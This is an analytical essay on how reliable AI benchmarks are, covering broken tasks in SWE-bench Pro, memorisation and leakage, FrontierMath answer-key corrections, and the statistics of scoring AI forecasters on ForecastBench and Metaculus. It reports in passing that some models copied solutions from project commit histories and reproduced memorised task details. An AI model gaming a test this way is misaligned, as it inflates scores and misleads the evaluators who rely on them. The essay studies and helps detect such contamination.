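When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI ran an automatic filter over the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 as broken. In the other, five software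 engineers reviewed each task, and they counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 70 per cent are sound, yet the best system passed 80.3 per cent. If b is the share of broken tasks and S is the score, even a system that passed every sound task must also have passed broken tasks making up at least S − (1 − b) of the benchmark. A score of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks, which gives the following minimums.

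| Count of broken tasks | Broken | Not broken | Broken tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 (28%) |
| OpenAI's rounded estimate | 219 | 512 | 75 (34%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (42%) |

The real numbers are probably higher, because no system is likely to pass every sound task. With 30 per cent of tasks broken, a system that passed 90 per cent of the sound ones would need to pass 58 per cent of the broken ones to reach the same score.

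Part of the explanation is that OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are too easy. An incomplete patch can pass such a task, so a high pass rate is expected. The agents' review put about 30 tasks in this group, and the engineers named lenient tests as the most common problem in about 69. Even if the best system passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 36 of the other 180 by the engineers' count. On these figures, lenient tests can explain more than half of the minimum overlap between broken and passed tasks, but not all of it. Their true share may be larger, because the engineers often found several faults in the same task.

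A system can also meet an unreasonable requirement by guessing well. Projects usually follow naming conventions, so a model that has read the surrounding code may pick the name the tests require. This is partly luck and partly skill, much like matching the official answer to the problem about the stalls.

Memorised or copied solutions are a third possibility. In its February audit, OpenAI found some signs that models had seen SWE-bench Pro tasks in training. These signs were rarer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code.

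Finally, the audit may count too many tasks as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. The ceiling would then be between 76 and 85 per cent, and a score of 80.3 per cent would need special explanation at the lower figure but not at the higher one. The two audits are closer than they look, because the independent one counted only ambiguous tasks and overly strict tests. Without the tasks whose main fault is overly lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts come to 23 and 25 per cent.

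The published totals do not show how many passes each explanation accounts for. Working that out would require a list of the broken tasks each system passed, along with the system's patches.

### Leakage or a wrong ceiling

If a system scores above the ceiling by more than luck can plausibly explain, either it had information that the test was meant to withhold or the evaluator set the ceiling too low. On 731 tasks, the standard error of a score near 80 per cent is about 1.5 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

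Leakage means that the score exaggerates the system's ability, but if the ceiling is too low because the auditors were too strict, the score may be fair. Lenient tests also make the score exaggerate ability, even though they raise the ceiling of the test as graded.

The most direct evidence comes from reading the answers to items that should have been impossible. One SWE-bench Verified task, taken from the Django project, has tests that need a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem report does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The task uses a version of Django from before that change, so the information came from the model's training data. If the model had derived the name from the code it was given, the task would have been harder than it should be, but not impossible. A complete and correct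 patch that uses no such knowledge suggests that the auditors were wrong to call the task broken.

Wrong keys can also help show that a system has seen the answer key, because a capable system that works out its own answers matches them less often than a guesser does. If a benchmark has 40 four-option items with wrong keys, a random guesser matches 16 or more less than 3 per cent of the time, so a system that matches 30 has very probably seen the keys.

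This check works best if the wrong answers in the key are arbitrary. The key of 74 for 26 + 58 is a poor choice, because anyone who forgets to carry the ten will get 74 without having seen the key. A key of 91 would be a good choice. Gema and colleagues found that in two MMLU subjects, professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason. The evidence for memorisation is weak in law, because a question that doesn't mention American law counts as faulty, but a solver who assumes American law will still match its key. The evidence is stronger in formal logic, where many of the keys are wrong.

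Evaluators can also ask a model what it remembers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the reference patch, so another model checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and the exact change to the code from little more than the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word. Such results prove that a model has seen the material, but not how much this raised its score. OpenAI says that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but gives no figure. Models may also have seen the material in any other benchmark made from public records, including one about past events.

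An evaluator can measure how much copying affects a score by blocking the suspected source of the answers and running the test again. Epoch AI now deletes any project history dated after the problem report and blocks internet access. If a system's score then drops sharply, the system had probably been copying.

New items that the system cannot have seen serve the same purpose when it is suspected of having seen the original items in training. Ishida and colleagues used new items to check whether an image classifier had overfit its test set, and in their case the estimated ceiling was wrong.

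### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 originally contained the 50 most difficult problems, and Tiers 1 to 3 contained the other 300. The answers are mostly large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so random guessing would score close to zero, and an honest solver will almost never match a wrong key.

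Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath rose over time. When it released the benchmark, it expected errors in 7 per cent of the problems. At the time of *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent but assumed 10 per cent to be on the safe side. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

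Before this, Epoch AI had corrected errors one at a time. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The first fixed a faulty grading program for one problem, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each gained a point when Epoch AI regraded their old answers. The second fixed an error in a problem statement. Epoch AI retested every model that had scored above 10 per cent on the corrected problem, and two of them solved it. The private part of Tier 4 had 48 problems, so each correction added about 2 percentage points to the score of any model that benefited. GPT-5.2 Pro gained both times.

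The June correction had a far larger effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the models' ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Scores on both versions have been published for few models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a marketing agency, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4 and 72.5 per cent on the new one, using figures from different sources.

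Wrong keys can explain most of that jump. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, so only 31, or 62 per cent, had been sound. A model that solves 72.5 per cent of the sound problems and gets no credit for the rest would score about 45 per cent. The reported 35 per cent is about 10 points lower, but the standard error on so few problems is about 7 points, and the two runs may have used different settings.

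The correction also means that many problems that had seemed too hard for models were probably faulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57 per cent, had been solved at least once by any model. It guessed that the models of the time could not get beyond 70 per cent however often they tried. After allowing 10 per cent for errors, it concluded that about 20 per cent of the problems were probably too hard for them. But the June update corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so the share without known errors was also 57 per cent. The solved problems and those without known errors need not be exactly the same ones, since models may have solved some problems whose faults did not affect the answer.

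FrontierMath also allows a test for leakage, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to most of it, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the two parts of the old version. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. On Tier 4, the figures were 25 and 55 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is some reassurance, but OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so an advantage there would have to reach about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance.

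OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 in a run by Epoch AI from 29 September 2026, according to LLM Reference's list of published results, *FrontierMath Tier 4*. An honest solver is very unlikely to match a wrong key by luck, so a perfect score suggests that few wrong keys remain, at least among the problems that OpenAI has never seen. This check would miss any mistake that the key and the model share. Epoch AI used AI systems to look for errors, and if those systems and GPT-6.1 Sol make the same mistake on a problem, the model will match a wrong key and receive the point. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review of the flagged problems, which would help catch bad corrections but not errors that no system flagged.

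## Scoring AI forecasts of real events

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about next year's election, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Questions about future events therefore avoid leaked answers, one of the main faults that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified. But chance affects every forecaster's score, so evaluators have to ask enough questions for the luck to average out. They also need a fair way to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

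### The three parts of a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, into three parts. The evaluator first groups the questions that received the same forecast. Let N be the number of questions, n_k the number in group k, f_k the forecast for that group, o_k the share of its events that happened, and ō the share that happened overall. Then

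Brier score = Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² / N − Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² / N + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if events happen exactly as often as the forecaster said they would. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the score, and a lower score is better. The last term, the outcome uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, which is how often the events happened, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

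Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 90 per cent chance and another 50 a 10 per cent chance, and that 45 of the first group and 5 of the second happen. The calibration error is zero, the resolution is 0.16 and the outcome uncertainty is 0.25, so the score is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would also have no calibration error, but would have no resolution either, and would score 0.25.

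If 90 and 10 per cent were the true probabilities, nobody could expect to score below 0.09, because even a perfect forecaster of an event with probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), the irreducible error. The outcome uncertainty is larger, at 0.25 here, and the difference between the two is the resolution that a perfect forecaster would achieve. For real events nobody knows that resolution, so Murphy's formula can't be used to work out how much forecasts could still improve.

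The formula helps explain why one system beats another. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins, which makes the formula approximate. Events happened in about 29 per cent of cases, so the outcome uncertainty was 0.207 for every model.

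| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

About 70 per cent of the gap between the best and worst models comes from resolution, which is how well a model tells likely events from unlikely ones. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but still did worse. Correcting Gemini 3 Pro's calibration would lower its score to about 0.121 at best, and any further gain would have to come from better resolution.

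Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favour the less useful one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5 per cent to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten, but the forecast is clearly more informative. The Brier score, on which lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

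The Brier score gives little credit for skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions on which the base rate is 50 per cent and 50 on which it is 5 per cent. A forecaster who knows only the base rates expects 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, or 0.149 overall. Perfect foresight about every rare event would lower the overall score only to 0.125. A forecaster who instead improved from 0.25 to 0.15 on the first half would score 0.099 and rank higher. If the rare events are wars or pandemics, many users would prefer the forecaster who predicted them. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting scores for rare and common events separately.

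### How many questions a contest needs

Suppose that every event in a contest has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and that one forecaster says 70 per cent each time while another says 60. As with the random outcomes in Levy's experiment, the better forecast scores only 0.01 better on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.092 per question. The expected gap reaches two standard errors at about 340 questions, but with that many questions the measured gap will still fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. The organisers need about 660 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

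These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. The contest needs more questions if many of them depend on the same war or election. The questions that Bosse and colleagues used included 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza.

One of their experiments shows how slowly evidence builds up. On 500 of the questions, they had GPT-5 research and forecast several smaller questions before Gemini 3 Pro answered the main one. The Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, and the new method scored better in 94.4 per cent of random resamples. This is encouraging, but the improvement could still be luck. The extra research also took place two days after the original research, when slightly more news was available.

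The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and AI systems on the website Metaculus, has only about fifty questions. On fifty questions like those in the example, the forecaster who says 60 per cent would beat the one who says 70 per cent about 22 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide to the Cup, because Metaculus scores forecasters relative to one another rather than by plain Brier scores.

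Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a system from the company Preseen came third, and it calls the contest a statistical dead heat. The results on fifty questions don't distinguish the leaders, but they are weak evidence that the leaders are equally good. Partway through the summer Cup, only two humans and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's entry was 40th.

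A contest that rewards only the winner also encourages gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts events in 2025 before the American presidential election of 2024. An honest system would average over both possible winners, while a gambling system would treat one candidate's victory as certain. If the candidates are equally likely to win and the election settles every question, the honest system forecasts 50 per cent each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. The gambling system scores either 0 or 1. Its expected score is twice as bad, yet it beats the honest system in half of all contests. Adding questions about the same year does not help, but testing the systems over several separate periods does, because the gambling system has to be lucky each time.

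### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a much larger contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Every night a program collects questions from nine sources (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities. The other five are databases, such as ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests.

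The organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks. Each set now contains 250 market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and 250 dataset questions built from templates. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its recent average. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. The two types count equally towards the overall score.

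AI systems enter at different times and answer different questions, so their plain Brier scores are not comparable. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Subtracting this from the forecaster's Brier score gives the forecaster's advantage over the market, with negative values meaning that the forecaster did better. On the 57 of the superforecasters' market questions whose outcomes are now known, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum user's reanalysis of the benchmark's public data.

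Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from the forecasts. They fit a model in which each score is the sum of one number for the forecaster, one for the question and a remainder. If almost everyone scored badly on a question, the model counts it as hard and reduces the penalty for a bad score on it.

This can link forecasters who have no questions in common. Suppose superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.03 in 2026. The method then rates the superforecasters and the new system as equal. The inference is sound only if the old model was equally good in both years. If it has become worse because its knowledge is out of date, it is easier to beat, and the method overrates the new system. The organisers limit this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than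 a year past the end of their training data.

In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier scores. This shows the adjustment is worth making, though a simulation can test it only under conditions its designers thought of.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, a scale from 0 to 100 calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the index. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 50, and a score of 100 would require certainty about every outcome, which no forecaster can achieve for uncertain events.

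The index can also change when the forecasts stay the same. To convert an adjusted score to the index, the organisers first add back the average difficulty of all questions. Dominus found that this average rose by 37 per cent between April and August 2026, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Anyone comparing index values from different months would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had become worse.

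### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether the leading systems and the superforecasters could be equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual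 threshold of 0.05, so the test did not detect a difference.

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. A one-sided p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about one standard error, which is compatible with no real difference or with one about twice as large as the measured gap. The evidence for parity is best for Cassi AI's system, where the gap is only about a quarter of a standard error.

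Cassi AI's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August, its adjusted score was −0.0220 and theirs was −0.0173. Dominus's 95 per cent intervals for the two scores are each about 0.034 wide, so the difference is less than half its standard error. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard includes new entries after as few as 225 dataset questions have resolved.

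The Forecasting Research Institute qualified its claim in several ways. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and the statistical link between those forecasts and the present becomes less reliable over time. Results may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The superforecasters' median is also only a human reference point, which AI systems may later exceed.

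Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its objections concern checkable facts. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, an average of about eight people answered each question, while even a basic commission for a client usually involves at least 16.

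This objection is strong against any claim that AI has matched the best that human forecasters can do, but weaker against the narrower claim that AI systems now match the median of experts who each forecast once. Still, the AI systems combine many forecasts and search for new information, so the comparison would be fairer if the human forecasters could use their normal methods too.

Good Judgment's other main objection is to the questions. Dataset questions, which determine half of the overall score, come with long historical records and clear base rates, and most resolve quickly, which suits AI systems. Their templates are now public, so developers can prepare for them. The market questions should be a better test of judgement, but the company argues that some are effectively dataset questions. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely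 answer from climate data.

Good Judgment also has evidence that early results on dataset questions are unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April only one still did, because more questions had resolved.

Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered. He heads Good Judgment and has invited AI companies to a contest in which both sides would have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. For market questions, some evidence suggests that the difference in question sets matters little. Dominus recalculated the humans' advantage over the market as if they had faced the current mix of near-certain and uncertain questions, and it changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This recalculation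 does not show whether market prices have become more accurate since 2024. If they have, the same advantage is harder to achieve now, and the comparison is unfair to the AI systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round and new dataset questions for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published results from the round by early October. A new round would remove the two-year gap, though Good Judgment warns that repeating the 2024 design would not fix the problem of experts working alone.

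### Base rates and market prices

A Brier score is easier to interpret next to the score of a simple method, such as always forecasting the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six language models with this method on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search for information. Always forecasting the base rate scored 0.216 on the later half of the questions.

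| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

Always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25, and the best model improved on that by 0.067. Always forecasting the base rate would have achieved half of that improvement. The smallest model did worse than the base-rate forecast, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was not significantly better than the base-rate forecast. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes of the same questions, whereas real forecasters would have to estimate it from earlier markets. The results are also weak evidence about systems that can search the web,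 since much of forecasting is finding current information.

The market price is a much harder standard because it reflects the research of many people with money at stake. But if forecasters can see the price, a model that copies it will score well without any forecasting skill. ForecastBench's prompts include the price of each market question from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

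Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged in August 2026 would have earned a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50 per cent. They scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

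The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, so copying the displayed price can't explain either result. Good Judgment suspects that some AI systems look up newer prices when they submit, but even copying the due-date price exactly would have scored only 72.3.

Dominus also tested whether each entry's advantage over the market on the due date could be luck. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi AI's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is only partly convincing for Cassi AI's system, because the institute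 singled it out for its high score on largely the same data.

Paleka and colleagues recommend giving every system the market price and scoring only its improvement on that price, so that copying the price earns no credit. ForecastBench's adjusted score for market questions already works almost this way, but the leaderboard's index doesn't show the point at which a forecaster starts to improve on the market price.

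Comparing forecasters with the market price does not measure their ability if they all follow that price closely. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices in its reasoning. Good Judgment reports that its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test that began in November 2024 contains too few outcomes to establish which forecaster is better.

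### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for real events takes months, so developers often run backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened while the developers try to keep the outcomes from it. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcomes still reach the system.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a system that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10 per cent in another. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have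 been confirmed by the date of the test.

Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers that looked for such clues answered more than 80 per cent of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

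Search engines can also leak information about the future to a forecasting system. A search restricted to pages from before October 2024 returned one dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Filtering out such pages does not fully solve the problem, because a modern search engine ranks old pages by what people now find important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A system could take such a ranking as a hint about the future even if every page it reads was written before the cutoff date.

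A model may also have information from after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o's official training data ended in October 2023, and by default it answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its data ended in November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting. It is safest to use only events that happened after the model's release.

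It is uncertain how much these leaks raise scores, and Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that published results are too good. Li and colleagues compared questions that resolved before the end of 2024 with those that resolved after June 2025. All four Claude models did slightly worse on the older questions, which is the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. This is only weak evidence against leakage, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and some of the supposedly unseen events may have been in the training data. Li and colleagues estimate that the training data of three of the four models ended after June 2025, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6's extended to January 2026.

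### Questions with the wrong outcome

Forecasting questions can have label errors too, because somebody has to decide what happened. Bosse and colleagues automated both this step and the question writing. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected those that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to check, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro later looked up each outcome, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 helped decide the 131 cases on which they disagreed.

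An expert forecaster then checked 100 random questions by hand and found four errors. The agents had recorded the wrong answer to two questions, and had answered two others they should have cancelled because the required data did not exist. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8. They estimate that 3.9 per cent of the questions needed cancelling, compared with a historical rate of about 8 per cent on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

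Wrongly recorded outcomes distort scores most on questions where good forecasters are confident. If a share e of outcomes is reversed at random, a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score for an event with probability p rises by e(1 − 2p)². Reversing 2 per cent of outcomes raises the expected score by about a third, from 0.0475 to 0.0637, for events with a probability of 5 per cent, but does not change it for events with a probability of 50 per cent.

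Such errors also change which forecast is best. If an event with a 5 per cent chance of happening has a 6.8 per cent chance of being recorded as having happened, a forecaster gets a better expected score by forecasting 6.8 per cent rather than 5. Under the logarithmic score, one wrongly recorded outcome can give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who was correctly certain. Paleka and colleagues show that, with such errors, forecasters can improve their logarithmic score by keeping their forecasts within fixed limits, whatever they believe.

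Real errors are unlikely to be random. Bosse and colleagues found that agents had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, and that they often could not search databases that require filling in a form. On a question about whether the United States would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list, the Gemini agents found no news of it and recorded the wrong answer. If such mistakes are common, they favour forecasters who lean towards "no".

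Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the study, so it may have gained from deciding the outcomes. Reversing one outcome changes the gap between two forecasters' scores on that question by at most twice the difference between their forecasts. If 2 per cent of outcomes were wrong and the two forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, the errors could explain at most 0.008 of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.015 lead over GPT-5.

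Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 on which the agents disagreed would take about 28 hours, but it would miss every mistake that all three agents shared.

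## How close the best forecasters are to the limit

If AI forecasters stop improving near the level of the best humans, the cause could be learning error in the systems or irreducible error due to the events themselves. This question is now practical because AI systems are close to that level. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

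Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, think that trained humans are essentially at the limit of irreducible error in geopolitical forecasting. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform these humans, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. Daniel Reeves also thinks that humans may be near the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Reeves in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* and gave odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

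### Small gains in sports and films

Reeves relies on *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 professional American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

Their football model needs only three numbers. It starts from the 58 per cent of games that home teams win, then adds half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins over their last 16 games:

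P(home team wins) = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away) / 2

If the home team won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors won 4 of theirs, the model gives the home team a 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25)/2, or 83 per cent, chance of winning. It leaves out injuries, the weather and almost everything else about the game. The model for films uses the number of screens and the number of web searches for the title in the week before release.

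The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The baseline makes the same forecast for every game or film.

| Prediction | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final point difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, whether the home team wins (1 or 0) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, natural logarithm of opening receipts | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

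The market's error was only about 3 per cent lower than the simple model's for football and 6 per cent lower for films. In baseball, where statisticians have an enormous amount of data, the two errors were the same after rounding.

The football market ought to be very hard to beat. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on the sport in 2008, so anyone who noticed a fact the market had missed could have made money from it. Goel and colleagues tried to improve on the market by correcting for which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3. The average forecast from an online contest for football fans was only 1 per cent worse than the market. Forecasters with very different amounts of information had similar errors, and the researchers suggested that "there may be rather severe limits to prediction".

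Percentages of the total error can make a gain look small, however, because the total includes error that nobody could avoid. Alexander points out that the football model, which used the teams' records, improved on the baseline by 0.8 points, and the betting market improved on the model by another 0.4, a further gain half the size of the first. In squared errors, the simple model achieved about 68 per cent of the market's improvement on the baseline. For films it achieved 98 per cent, so Alexander's point is much weaker there. But the film market used play money, which makes it a less convincing substitute for the best possible forecaster.

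Forecasting methods can have similar errors without being near the limit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study of imitated coin flips, two theories had almost the same error, and both missed about 85 per cent of the predictable pattern. Nobody can build a table of every possible football game to check whether the market also misses predictable patterns.

### Whether sports are a special case

Alexander's main objection is that leagues design sports to be hard to predict. They cap salaries and share out new players to keep the teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest with a known winner. If most games are close to coin tosses, even an excellent forecaster can do only slightly better than a poor one.

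Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the football comparison using only the 37 per cent of games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9. The baseline's error rose from 14.5 to 15.1 points, as they expected. But the simple model's error was 13.5, compared with 13.2 and 13.0 for the two betting markets, so the markets still had only a small advantage.

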